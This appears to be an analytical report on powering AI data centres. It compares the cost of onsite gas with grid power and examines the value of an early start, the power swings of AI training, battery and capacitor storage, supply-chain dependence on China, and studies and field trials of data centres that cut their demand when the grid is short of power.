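Power from an onsite plant with a 25-year life would cost 40% to 70% more than the $60 per megawatt-hour that large industrial customers pay for grid power in the cheapest states, such as Texas and Louisiana. On the IEA's figures for 85% availability, it would cost at least three times the grid price. The IEA's basic conclusion that onsite gas is more expensive than cheap American grid power holds on both estimates.

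A new data centre may not be able to buy power at $60. Existing customers pay that price, but a new gigawatt of demand often requires new lines and power plants. Rabobank puts the grid alternatives at $90 to $95, about the same as an onsite plant with a 25-year life. Holbrook and colleagues say that cheap gigawatt-scale grid connections no longer exist. They sell research to the onsite power industry, but other researchers also think current tariffs understate the cost of serving a data centre.

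In Europe, whether onsite gas power costs much more than grid power can depend on the plant's assumed lifetime. Spencer and colleagues estimate that onsite gas power costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, compared with the average of about $150 that industrial customers in the European Union pay for grid power. With a 25-year life and gas at its 2025 price, onsite power would have cost about $152 to $171, close to the grid price.

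The conflict in the Middle East has since made onsite gas power in Europe much less attractive. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 interrupted almost 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, according to Huxiu's *美以伊战争冲击全球天然气市场* (2026), a summary of the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). European gas averaged nearly $16 per MBtu in the second quarter. In July, futures prices implied an average of just under $15 for the whole year.

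The gas price then rose again and was €75 per megawatt-hour on 24 September, according to *Halfway to reality* (Kennedy, 2026). At 40% efficiency, the gas needed to generate one megawatt-hour of electricity would cost about €188, more than European industry had been paying for grid electricity. A week later, Gas Outlook (2026) reported that gas prices had fallen from their recent highs but that energy executives expected the market to stay tight. European grid prices also rise with gas prices because gas plants often set the wholesale price, though wind, solar and nuclear power reduce the effect.

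The benchmark price for American gas, Henry Hub, averaged $2.95 per MBtu in the second quarter, 7.5% less than a year earlier, and futures implied slightly more than $3.50 for the full year. American export terminals were already running at full capacity, which probably kept foreign buyers from bidding up the price. The conflict widened the price gap between American and foreign gas that had already concentrated onsite gas plants in the United States.

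| Gas price | Fuel cost per MWh | Total, 26 turbines, 25-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 per MBtu (US benchmark, expected 2026 average) | $30 | $80 |
| $4 (IEA's US assumption) | $34 | $84 |
| $12 (European benchmark, 2025) | $102 | $152 |
| $15 (European benchmark, 2026 average expected in July) | $128 | $178 |

Each extra dollar per MBtu in the gas price adds $8.53 per megawatt-hour to the cost of power at the IEA's efficiency. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, found a larger increase of about $11.60 for simple turbine plants, using a model that accounts for hot weather and part-load operation. They also used each state's industrial gas prices, which can be far above the benchmark. The price in eastern Colorado was $7.70 per MBtu, which would raise the IEA-style total from $84 to about $115 per megawatt-hour. A large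 data centre can partly reduce its exposure to high gas prices by paying more for a combined-cycle plant.

### What an earlier start is worth

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, which gives developers a strong reply to all these calculations. On the IEA's figures, onsite power at $180 to $220 per MWh instead of $60 would cost a 1 GW data centre an extra $740 million to $980 million a year. If the power plant had a 25-year life, the extra would be about $150 million to $200 million a year.

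The IEA puts the cost of an AI data centre, including computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $40 billion to $50 billion for 1 GW. The extra cost of onsite power is at most about 2.5% of that each year. If the finished data centre stood idle for a year, the lost return on the money invested, at 7%, would be $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion, about three to five times the IEA's higher estimate of the yearly extra power cost.

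The value of the computing strengthens the argument. Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud business could earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, it would earn back the extra yearly cost of power in about a month, even using the IEA's figures. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that companies selling the output of AI models could earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%. At that rate, an onsite plant costing $5 billion per gigawatt of computers would pay for itself in 20 days.

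That last figure is a best case. A company can earn it only if it has a leading model and customers for everything the data centre produces, and because the figure is a gross margin, it excludes the cost of developing the model. Computers used for training bring in no direct revenue. The rental figure is safer for judging a typical project, and it is still large enough to support the developers' case.

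#### A speed-adjusted cost

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, put the value of speed into the levelised cost itself. They treat the computing that a company loses while it waits for power as another cost of the power plant:

speed-adjusted cost = present value of (capital + running costs + lost computing) ÷ present value of electricity delivered.

*Present value* means that costs and output count for less the later they come, with a discount rate of 7% a year in their main case. They value each hour of lost computing on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at its market rental price of $2.40. For a data centre with 100,000 of these chips and a peak demand of 131 MW, a year's delay costs $2.1 billion. That is about $16 billion per gigawatt, somewhat more than Pandey and colleagues' estimate of cloud revenue.

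The study compared a grid connection, onsite gas turbines, and onsite solar panels with batteries at 4,317 places in the United States. The grid was generally cheapest before counting the value of time. With it included, solar with batteries was cheapest at 85% of the locations if the site distributed power as direct current, which avoids some losses and equipment. The grid was cheapest at almost all the others.

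Speed therefore doesn't automatically favour gas. The researchers assumed that solar takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. When they cut the time for gas to three years, gas became the cheapest choice at 35% of locations, and solar's share fell to 55%.

The solar result also depends on favourable assumptions. The sites would need hundreds or thousands of acres, and the study assumed that developers could get the land without delay. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't yet available at scale. For gas, the study included only turbines, not the quicker engines and fuel cells.

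The method probably also overstates the cost of waiting, because it counts the full rental income from the chips as lost without subtracting what the company would save by buying them later. A developer who knows a site won't have power until 2030 can install the chips somewhere else or wait for a newer model. The full loss applies only if the chips have already arrived and no other data centre has room for them.

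#### How much reserve is worth buying

The value of computing time also helps show whether the overbuild is worth its cost. In the example with 95% availability, the 26th turbine costs about $12 million a year, including upkeep, and reduces the time below full power from 11 hours a year to two. For most of those nine hours, the plant would otherwise be only one turbine short. At the rental price above, the extra turbine would save less than $1 million worth of computing a year if the operator could switch off just the affected servers, but about $16 million worth if the shortage shut down the whole site.

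A 26th turbine is therefore a good investment only for a data centre that can't reduce its demand in an orderly way. Newkirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for solar plants. Raising availability from 90% to 99% was usually worth the cost, but the value of the computing alone never justified going beyond 99.9%.

Some companies already accept less reserve capacity. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI in Memphis and Crusoe in Abilene could avoid overbuilding their bridge plants because they were training models. Large training jobs often stop anyway when a chip fails, and can resume later. An outage does more harm at a data centre that answers customers' requests, so the IEA's range of 30% to 70% probably fits that kind of site better than one used only for training.

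### Whether onsite plants are faster

The developers' argument only works if the onsite plant starts earlier. Spencer and colleagues doubt that it necessarily will, because turbines have long waits, the plant needs permits and construction, and some regions lack pipeline capacity. Making the plant reliable lengthens the wait, since a developer who needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines has to find 30% to 70% more of the scarcest equipment.

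Spare turbines can also complicate the air permit, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026). American regulators assess what a plant could emit if every machine ran at full power all year. A simple turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant needs a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even a plant with good pollution controls would reach that limit for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. The developer can avoid the review by accepting a legal cap on emissions, but must then show that the cap is realistic.

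This went wrong at Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico with the delayed pipeline. In November 2025 the developer applied for two separate turbine plants, each with a proposed cap just under the 250-ton limit. One plant could have emitted 521 tons, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. The state's environment department said it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold, so the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. In August the state's Supreme Court put the new permit proceeding on hold.

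In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas to reach the site in April or May 2027 and the plant to run at its full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. That would be more than two and a half years after the first permit applications, which is quicker than a five-year wait for the grid but slower than a grid connection in the fastest states.

Other onsite projects can move much faster. Pandey and colleagues put the wait for gas engines at 15 to 24 months in late 2025, and fuel cells take only weeks to install once they arrive. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its air permit in less than four weeks for a fee of $900. xAI started its first Memphis cluster within four months by renting turbines on trailers, though it ran some of its turbines without permits.

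The IEA's warning is therefore most convincing for large turbines and for states with strict permits, and least convincing for engines and fuel cells in Texas, where much of the building is happening. The IEA's cost calculation covers only turbines of 50 to 300 MW, so it excludes the engines and fuel cells that developers are increasingly choosing.

By a rough break-even calculation, an onsite plant would have to start 11 to 18 months before the grid connection to cover the extra cost of its power. Based on the IEA's figures, that extra cost is $3.7 billion to $4.9 billion over five years for 1 GW. The data centre would make about $3.3 billion to $4 billion a year if a third of the cloud revenue given by Pandey and colleagues is profit. With a 25-year plant life, the extra cost over the same five years would be only $0.7 billion to $1 billion, and starting two to four months early would be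 enough.

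## Measurements of AI power swings and the use of batteries

AI training can change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts in less than a second, which makes it harder for an onsite gas plant or the grid to balance supply and demand.

### Why the chips move together

Developers train a large model by splitting one calculation across thousands of chips. Each chip works on its share, exchanges results with the others and waits until all are ready for the next step. The chips run near full power while they calculate and have little to do while they wait. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply to smooth these swings, reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% almost instantly when the chip starts communicating with others. Chips also wait together while the system saves a copy of the model, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data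 Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Answering users' requests tends to cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

Millions of customers switch things on and off independently, so the total load on a grid normally changes smoothly. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) calls this load diversity. A training job lacks this diversity because one program controls when every chip starts and stops.

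*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the effect for 100,000 H100s. Each draws 700 W at work and about 100 W when idle, and 10% of the electricity is lost in the power supply, so the swing is

100,000 × (700 W − 100 W) ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 MW.

This is calculated, not measured, and assumes that every chip goes idle at the same moment. Measured swings repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds.

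### From 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second

Spencer and colleagues cite a measured case in which the power draw of one block of a data centre, used for AI training, rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in 0.25 seconds. They took it from GridLab's *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, which the engineering firm Elevate Energy Consulting wrote in 2025. They don't name the site or say how often such jumps happen there, so the case shows that such jumps are possible but not whether they are typical.

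The numbers in the IEA's example are plausible. The block's lower power level is 20% of its higher one, which matches the 80% fall in an H100's power. The speed is also physically possible. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply delays the effect, so a whole site takes at least about 50 milliseconds to ramp, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of measurements and models. The jump in the IEA's example took five times as long.

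No gas turbine could follow a 24 MW rise in a quarter of a second. Spencer and colleagues say that a typical turbine adapted from a jet engine, once running, can change its output by about half its capacity per minute. A 50 MW turbine would therefore need almost a minute to add 24 MW. Turbines alone would need a combined capacity of about 11.5 GW to follow the rise, although the block uses only 30 MW. In practice, the turbine's spinning mass would supply the missing energy at first, and the turbine would slow down. Repeated jolts like this can strain the machine.

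An ordinary electricity meter wouldn't show these swings. If the block spent half its time at each level, a meter that recorded the average every 15 minutes would show a steady 18 MW. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, therefore wants high-resolution meters at each large site. Even the data centre's operator may not be able to predict the swings if a customer's computing job causes them, according to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*.

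### Oscillations on the grid

Training rhythms do reach the grid. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, recorded a regular rise and fall in demand about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a fault in the stability of the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

Groups of power plants in different regions naturally swing against each other, with each swing lasting roughly one to ten seconds. A large load that rises and falls at the same rate can make those swings grow, just as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. This effect is called resonance. The Dominion record shows power rising and falling at such a rate, but it does not show that this caused resonance.

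Other oscillations came from the data centres' electrical equipment. One in Dominion's area repeated almost 15 times a second and lasted about two hours. The data centre's owner confirmed that the part of its UPS that takes in grid power had caused it. At a Meta site, the servers' power supplies interacted with the site's wiring and produced a similar disturbance. The equipment that protects a data centre can therefore disturb the grid regardless of the chips' workload.

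### When data centres drop off the grid

The largest sudden changes have happened when many data centres disconnected from the grid at once. In northern Virginia, demand fell by 1,500 MW in July 2024 and by 1,800 MW in February 2025, according to *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, a set of slides on the Elevate report (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025). The second drop was 75 times as large as the jump in the IEA's example.

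These events begin with a fault on a power line, which makes the voltage dip. Each data centre's UPS detects the dip and switches the site to backup power to protect its equipment. The grid then has more generation than demand, which raises its frequency and voltage. BTW Media attributes a drop in demand of around 1,800 MW to UPS systems responding this way. Thomas and colleagues say dozens of data centres disconnected in the Virginia events because nobody had coordinated their protective settings with the grid.

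The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has analysed many such losses since 2022. According to NERC (2026), planning studies had not predicted them. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports that one loss of more than 1 GW caused no outage, but that NERC warned the risk would grow with the size of the losses. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, in May 2026.

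These losses are stronger evidence of a danger to the grid than the training swings are, because they were much larger and happened repeatedly. But they aren't specific to AI, since any data centre with the same UPS settings could respond the same way.

According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, the alert applies to grid companies, which had to report their progress by 3 August. It will affect data centres mainly through the terms of their grid connections. In June, California's grid operator, CAISO, proposed such terms in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), including limits on how fast demand may change.

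### Denser racks and 800-volt direct current

Swings are growing partly because each rack uses more power. Spencer and colleagues report that a rack of Nvidia AI chips drew about 13 kW in 2020. A rack of Blackwell chips, the current generation when they wrote, draws 130 kW, and one from the announced Rubin generation will draw 600 kW, about as much as 65 households use at their peak. If a single Rubin rack's power fell by 80%, demand would drop by 480 kW.

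The tenfold rise from 13 to 130 kW is probably overstated. Spencer and colleagues say the 13 kW includes ordinary processors, storage and networking, but the rack's 32 AI chips, at 400 W each, would use 12.8 kW alone. In the Blackwell rack, the 72 AI chips use 72 of the 130 kW. Counting only AI chips, power per rack rose between five and six times.

Denser racks need thicker cables or a higher voltage. At the usual 400 volts, a 600 kW rack would draw about 1,500 amperes. At 800 volts, it would draw half as much. Heat loss grows with the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the copper would then lose no more energy. Without such a change, Spencer and colleagues expect the power equipment to take up as much space as the computers.

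Designers also want to replace alternating current, which the grid supplies, with direct current, which chips and batteries use. In a conventional data centre, electricity may switch between the two several times, losing some energy each time. Converting it once, near where it enters the building, avoids some of those losses. But direct current is harder to interrupt safely, so the system needs electronics that can react to a fault within microseconds.

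The new design could eventually use solid-state transformers, which change the voltage with semiconductors and need 70% less material than conventional ones. But they often need more cooling and have a lower peak efficiency than the best conventional transformers. Large ones aren't yet commercially available, so they won't soon shorten the two-to-three-year wait for transformers. The IEA expects many data centres to keep using 400-volt alternating current.

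### Storage from milliseconds to hours

Storage lets generators supply roughly the average demand while the chips' power use fluctuates. The type of storage depends on how long it has to work. The table applies the timescales in the IEA report to its 30 MW example. The energy figures are rough calculations, and the four-hour battery is an illustration.

| Timescale | Equipment | Main job | Energy needed |
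|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Capacitors | Absorb the fastest jumps | 0.3 kWh (24 MW for 50 milliseconds) |
| Seconds | Batteries in the racks or nearby | Fill the gap while a turbine adds 24 MW | 190 kWh |
| Minutes | UPS or other batteries | Carry the whole block while a turbine starts | 2,500 kWh (30 MW for five minutes) |
| Hours | Large battery systems | Supply the site or support the grid | 120,000 kWh (30 MW for four hours) |

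Following a swing takes a lot of power but little energy. The 190 kWh in the second row is about what two or three electric cars hold, but the battery has to deliver up to 24 MW almost instantly. A swing every 2.5 seconds also adds up to almost 35,000 a day, which would wear out a battery quickly. Capacitors store energy in an electric field instead of through a chemical reaction, so they can handle the fastest swings and reduce wear on the batteries.

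*EasyRider* puts the storage in the rack. When the rack's power drops by 80%, the power drawn from the grid falls gradually over tens of seconds. xAI's Tesla batteries in Memphis similarly smooth power swings for a whole site.

#### UPS equipment and longer-duration batteries

Spencer and colleagues expect the world's data centres to add more than 100 GW of UPS capacity by 2030. This figure mostly reflects the number of new data centres, since each needs a UPS big enough to carry its computers, and doesn't measure AI power swings. The added equipment won't necessarily help the grid, and if UPS settings don't change, it could enlarge sudden losses of demand like those in Virginia.

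The IEA counts longer-duration batteries at data centres separately, and puts their capacity at around 5 GW in 2025, rising to a projected 20 to 25 GW by 2030. These batteries can smooth power swings, cover for a turbine that fails, or cut the site's demand on the grid at peak times. The United States would have 10 to 12 GW of them, compared with more than 90 GW of large batteries connected directly to the grid.

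Batteries that run for hours could matter much more to the grid than UPS batteries, despite their lower total power, provided their owners have a reason to share them. 100 GW of UPS batteries would hold about 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) if they last five minutes, while 20 GW of longer-duration batteries would hold 80 GWh if they last four hours.

### Google's 30 GWh battery in Minnesota

The IEA says a data centre operator recently agreed to the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record, but doesn't identify the deal. It is almost certainly Google's agreement with the utility Xcel Energy for a data centre in Minnesota, announced in February 2026. The battery would deliver 300 MW for up to 100 hours, or 30 GWh, and Xcel calls it the largest by energy announced anywhere, according to Utility Dive.

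Form Energy, an American start-up, will supply the battery. Its cells generate electricity by rusting iron with oxygen from the air, and charging them turns the rust back into iron. Fortune (2026) puts the cost at about a tenth that of lithium-ion batteries. But the cells return only 50% to 70% of the energy used to charge them, compared with 90% for lithium-ion, according to EEPower. Delivering 30 GWh would therefore take 43 to 60 GWh of charging. Such losses can be acceptable in a battery that stores cheap wind power for a week with little wind, but not in one that charges and discharges all day.

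The battery will be on Xcel's grid, along with 1,400 MW of new wind power and 200 MW of solar, and Google says it will pay all the costs of its electric service. The battery is therefore a way to supply the data centre through long periods of little wind or sun, not to smooth swings lasting seconds. It also shouldn't count towards the IEA's 20 to 25 GW, which covers batteries at data centres. Form's chief executive expects to ship the first modules by the end of 2028, so the agreement is evidence of demand for such batteries, but there is no evidence yet from it of how well they work at this size.

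### Wasting computation to smooth demand

Operators can also remove swings without storage by giving the chips useless calculations to do while they wait. The IEA calls this "compute burn". *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program of this kind that draws up to 800 W. When engineers tested it on a large training cluster, it removed the power pulses completely. They rejected a version that responded to events in the training software because it would have required too many changes to the software.

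Keeping chips at full power can use considerably more electricity. Suppose an H100 works 80% of the time at 700 W and idles the rest at 100 W, as in the calculation of the 66.7 MW swing. It would average 580 W, so keeping it at 700 W all the time would use 21% more electricity. For 100,000 chips, the extra electricity would be about 117 GWh a year, including losses in the power supply.

At $60 per megawatt-hour, the wasted electricity would cost about $7 million a year. By Newkirk and colleagues' figures, the same chips would rent for about $2.1 billion a year, so an operator could easily decide to accept the waste. The operator also wouldn't need a bigger grid connection, because peak demand would stay the same. A lithium-ion battery doing the same smoothing would waste about 10 W per chip instead of 120 W, but the operator would have to buy it and find room for it.

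### China's share of the supply

China makes nearly all of those batteries. Spencer and colleagues give China's share of several parts and materials that the new data centre designs need.

| Part or material | Use in data centres | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium | Chips that lower the voltage at the rack | 99% |
| Silicon carbide | Converting grid power to 800-volt direct current | About 50% |
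| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers | About 60% |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing swings and backup | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

Silicon carbide looks the least concentrated of the four, but low prices from fast-growing Chinese companies helped bankrupt the leading American producer in 2025. China also has 95% of the market for high-purity silicon. Moving to 800-volt direct current would save copper but make data centres more dependent on materials from China.

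The IEA reports that trade restrictions over the past year have targeted batteries, battery components and minerals for power electronics. The shares show how exposed data centres are to such restrictions, but the IEA doesn't estimate how far the restrictions have raised prices or delayed deliveries.

Switching to sodium-ion batteries wouldn't reduce the dependence on China, because almost all the factories that make them are also there. Form Energy makes its iron-air batteries in West Virginia, but they are designed to discharge over days.

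## Studies and trials of data centres that cut their demand on request

Many grids are short of power for only a few dozen hours a year. A data centre that could use less in those hours might not need to wait for new lines or buy its own turbines. In their 2025 report, Spencer and colleagues calculated that existing power systems have room for all the data centre capacity they expect by 2035 if operators can cut demand in 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, or about 9 to 88 hours. They repeated the claim in 2026.

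A load duration curve, which ranks the hours of the year from highest demand to lowest, helps show why so few hours matter. One example is a grid with a peak demand of 10 GW to which a data centre adds a constant 1 GW.

| Rank of the hour | Existing demand | With the data centre | Cut needed to stay at 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 GW | 11.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 10th | 9.7 GW | 10.7 GW | 0.7 GW |
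| 30th | 9.4 GW | 10.4 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 60th | 9.2 GW | 10.2 GW | 0.2 GW |
| 88th | 9.0 GW | 10.0 GW | none |

If the data centre always runs at full power, the peak rises to 11 GW and the grid needs another gigawatt of new supply, plus a reserve. If it makes the cuts in the table, the existing plants are enough. The cuts add up to about 30 GWh, or 0.35% of the 8,760 GWh the data centre would otherwise use in a year.

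A second data centre of the same size is harder to add. If existing demand exceeds 8 GW for 700 hours a year, the two data centres would have to share cuts in demand during all 700 hours.

### Estimates for whole power systems

Spencer and colleagues counted new capacity as feasible if it didn't raise a system's peak, which they measured from the 100 highest hours in ten years of weather. By this measure, the United States could add up to 70 GW of data centres if they cut their demand in 1% of hours. China could add all its expected capacity with cuts in 0.2% of hours. Periods of stress would last three to five hours on average. In half of the stressed hours, the grid could still supply about four-fifths of the data centres' normal demand, so they would give up 0.3% of their electricity over the year.

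Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) at Duke University reached a similar figure for the United States in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that account for 95% of the country's summer peak. They added a constant new load to each area and increased it until keeping total demand below the area's highest past summer or winter peak would require cutting a set share of the new load's energy.

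| Share of energy given up | Average hours with some cut | Room in the US | Room in PJM | Room in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85 | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW |
| 0.5% | 177 | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW |
| 1% | 366 | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW |

Duke's percentages are shares of energy, while the IEA's are shares of hours. The IEA's 1% of hours therefore corresponds to Duke's top row, and its 70 GW is close to Duke's 76 GW. Comparing the IEA's figure with Duke's 1% row would wrongly suggest a 56 GW disagreement.

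The IEA's claim may hold for the country as a whole but fail in the places where developers most want to build. PJM expected data centres to add 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030, more than twice the new demand it has room for if that demand is cut in about 1% of hours. In Texas, a tenth of the capacity in the August 2026 queue would be 47 GW, about seven times the room shown in the top row of the table.

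Other customers also want the spare capacity. Norris and colleagues cite a forecast that US peak demand will grow by 128 GW by 2029, and an estimate that data centres will account for up to 65 GW of that. Most of the rest would come from customers such as factories, which will use much of the same spare capacity unless utilities build more for them. However, Norris and colleagues' estimate of the spare capacity is too low because it leaves out the reserve plants that grids keep above their highest past peak.

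Neither total shows whether the power could reach the data centres. Norris and colleagues warn that a flexible data centre could overload a local line even if it keeps regional demand below its peak. They also ignored the time power plants need to start up and change their output. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) adds that such estimates can't establish what flexibility is worth, because they don't show when a grid would otherwise have built the capacity that flexibility postpones.

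### What changes when the model includes power lines

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) used a real utility's transmission data to model a 500 MW data centre at each of six sites in PJM. Two sites had enough line capacity all year, while the other four lacked it for at least part of the year.

| Site | Power available at all times | Hours of cuts a year | Deepest cut | Longest cut |
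|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

These cuts result only from limits on the power lines. A shortage of power plants across PJM would add about 32 hours of cuts a year, in two or three episodes of up to 16 hours each. The grid could still supply full power for more than 99% of the year.

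The study's best-known result, that a flexible data centre could reach full power three to five years sooner, depends on assumed construction times. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that a data centre and an ordinary connection take two years and a major line upgrade takes five to seven, and the speed-up is the difference. They found from the model itself that the cuts would be rare enough for a developer to accept.

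Flexibility doesn't remove the need for gas turbines in this study either. To meet PJM's rules on generating capacity, the cheapest plan for Koala included about 200 MW of onsite gas generators, which a developer would have to find in the same tight market as everyone else.

Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and two of the three organisations behind it, Camus and encoord, sell software for this kind of planning. The researchers also tested most sites one at a time, although two were only about 10 miles apart and neighbouring data centres would compete for the same lines.

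The results are sensitive to how strictly the model treats breakdowns. In June, encoord (2026) reported that requiring the modelled grid to withstand the loss of a line reduced the power available at all times at one PJM location from 520 to 350 MW. The requirement also raised the deepest cut from 80 to 250 MW and increased the energy lost to cuts more than eightfold.

Kim, Dong and Xie, in *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*, found smaller benefits on an artificial grid the size of Texas's. Without flexibility, 193 locations could take a 1 GW data centre. If the data centre cut its demand by 15% for four hours around the evening peak, 226 could. If it cut demand by 20% but caught up on the work later, the number was lower, at 210, because catching up also uses the power lines. For a 2 GW data centre, the two kinds of flexibility raised the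 number of locations from 57 to 68 or 69.

These gains are modest partly because the cuts were shallow. At Hare the data centre would have had to give up almost two-thirds of its peak demand in the worst hour. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) criticises the system-wide estimates for assuming that developers will build where the grid has room, when they also need land, water, fibre-optic cables and workers.

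### Batteries, cooling and computation

A data centre can draw less from the grid by running onsite batteries or generators, using less power for cooling, or moving or delaying computation.

Onsite power is the only one of these options that can replace the whole supply without interrupting the computers. Batteries suit cuts of a few hours. Google has a 2.75 MW battery at a data centre in Belgium that can run for two hours, according to Spencer and colleagues. Most data centres already have backup generators, but noise and air pollution limits restrict how long they can run. In Hare's 16-hour event, the data centre would need about 2,300 MWh, almost four times what the battery in the cheapest plan could hold, so the plan also relied on gas generators and reduced computation.

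Cooling allows smaller cuts in demand, since it uses at most about 30% of a data centre's electricity. An operator can make ice or chill water in advance and switch off the chillers when demand peaks. A data centre in Lille, France, has an ice store that can replace a 700 kW chiller for half an hour. Longer cuts would need much more storage.

Computing work offers more room to cut demand, at least in principle, because an operator can pause a training job, slow down the chips, or send work to a data centre in another region. Spencer and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 50% of computing work could be delayed. Cloud companies already sell spare computing capacity at discounts of up to 90% to customers who accept that it may stop without notice. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) models two sites drawing about 4 and 4.7 GW in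 the most constrained hour. In the model, delaying non-urgent jobs cut their demand in that hour by 20% and 16%, and the delayed work ran after midnight.

An operator can't postpone users' questions for hours, but it can send some of them to a smaller AI model that uses less power. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) found that this could reduce demand within seconds and keep it down, as long as enough chips were free to run the smaller models. However, a smaller model may give worse answers.

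Few sites could rely on adjusting their computation alone. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that this could reduce or shift up to 25% of demand for 20 hours a year. That would cover the worst hour at Koala with no margin, but less than half of what Hare needs. The IEA's figures imply that in about a fifth of stressed hours, the grid could supply no more than half the usual power. In those hours, most data centres would also need batteries or generators.

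### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, that tested whether software could reduce the power used by AI jobs without making them miss their deadlines. The trial used a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data centre. The software reduced the cluster's power use during peak demand at two local utilities, on 1 and 3 May 2025, and every job stayed within its agreed service limits. The engineers also replayed a Californian grid emergency from August 2020, and the cluster smoothly made the requested reductions.

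The trial was small. At about 400 W each, the chips would draw roughly 100 kW, and the whole cluster, including the rest of the servers, would draw less than a thousandth as much power as a 500 MW data centre. The engineers also forecast the two peaks, so the software had time to prepare.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports harder tests on clusters of the size companies use in production. The software responded to grid instructions in real time, held demand down for sustained periods, and moved work between data centres, while high-priority jobs kept their normal service. These tests are better evidence that the method can work in daily operation.

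Both trials tested cutting demand by adjusting computation, not cooling or onsite power. This was sensible because engineers already know that a battery can replace grid power for a few hours. But the network studies rely on combinations of all these methods, with cuts lasting up to 16 hours. A successful trial of one method doesn't show that a whole site could manage such cuts.

Google has more routine experience of cutting demand. Norris and colleagues report that it has delayed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the south-eastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. Bitcoin miners in Texas have made much larger cuts. One company at times cut its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining. Miners can stop because an hour of their computing is worth little, unlike an hour of AI computing.

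### Idle chips, service contracts and the value of an early start

AI chips are so expensive that their owner loses far more by switching them off than it saves on electricity. On the figures Newkirk and colleagues used to value getting power earlier, one megawatt-hour runs about 760 H100 chips for an hour, including cooling and other equipment, and those chips would rent for about $1,830. The electricity might cost $60, and power prices rarely rise high enough to make switching off worthwhile.

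Delaying work costs less than losing it, but the operator then needs spare chips to catch up. Spencer and colleagues estimate that buying the extra servers costs about $700 per megawatt-hour shifted. A battery used 50 times a year costs about the same, while one used 300 times a year costs less than $100 per megawatt-hour, since it can also store cheap power for use in expensive hours. In most recent years, electricity in Texas has cost more than $700 per megawatt-hour for over 50 hours, so flexible computing could sometimes pay for itself there. AI servers are busy about 90% of the time, and shifting work into the remaining 10% costs almost nothing.

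Many data centre operators don't control the computers in their buildings. In a shared ("colocation") data centre, a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants run their own servers. Spencer and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that the landlord may not be able to see which jobs could wait. Labels showing how urgent each job is would help. Operators may also have promised their customers uninterrupted service, with strict penalties for interruptions. To change those terms they need new contracts, which they can't write until the grid company tells them how often, by how much and for how long it may cut their supply.

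The strongest reply to these objections is that a flexible data centre can open earlier. The IEA's cuts remove 0.3% of a year's electricity. Even if the operator lost all the computing this electricity would have powered, it would lose about 26 hours of normal operation. Opening just over a day earlier would make up for a year of cuts, and the developers in the PJM study hope to gain years. This is why Spencer and colleagues think a faster connection will attract more developers than payments for cutting demand.

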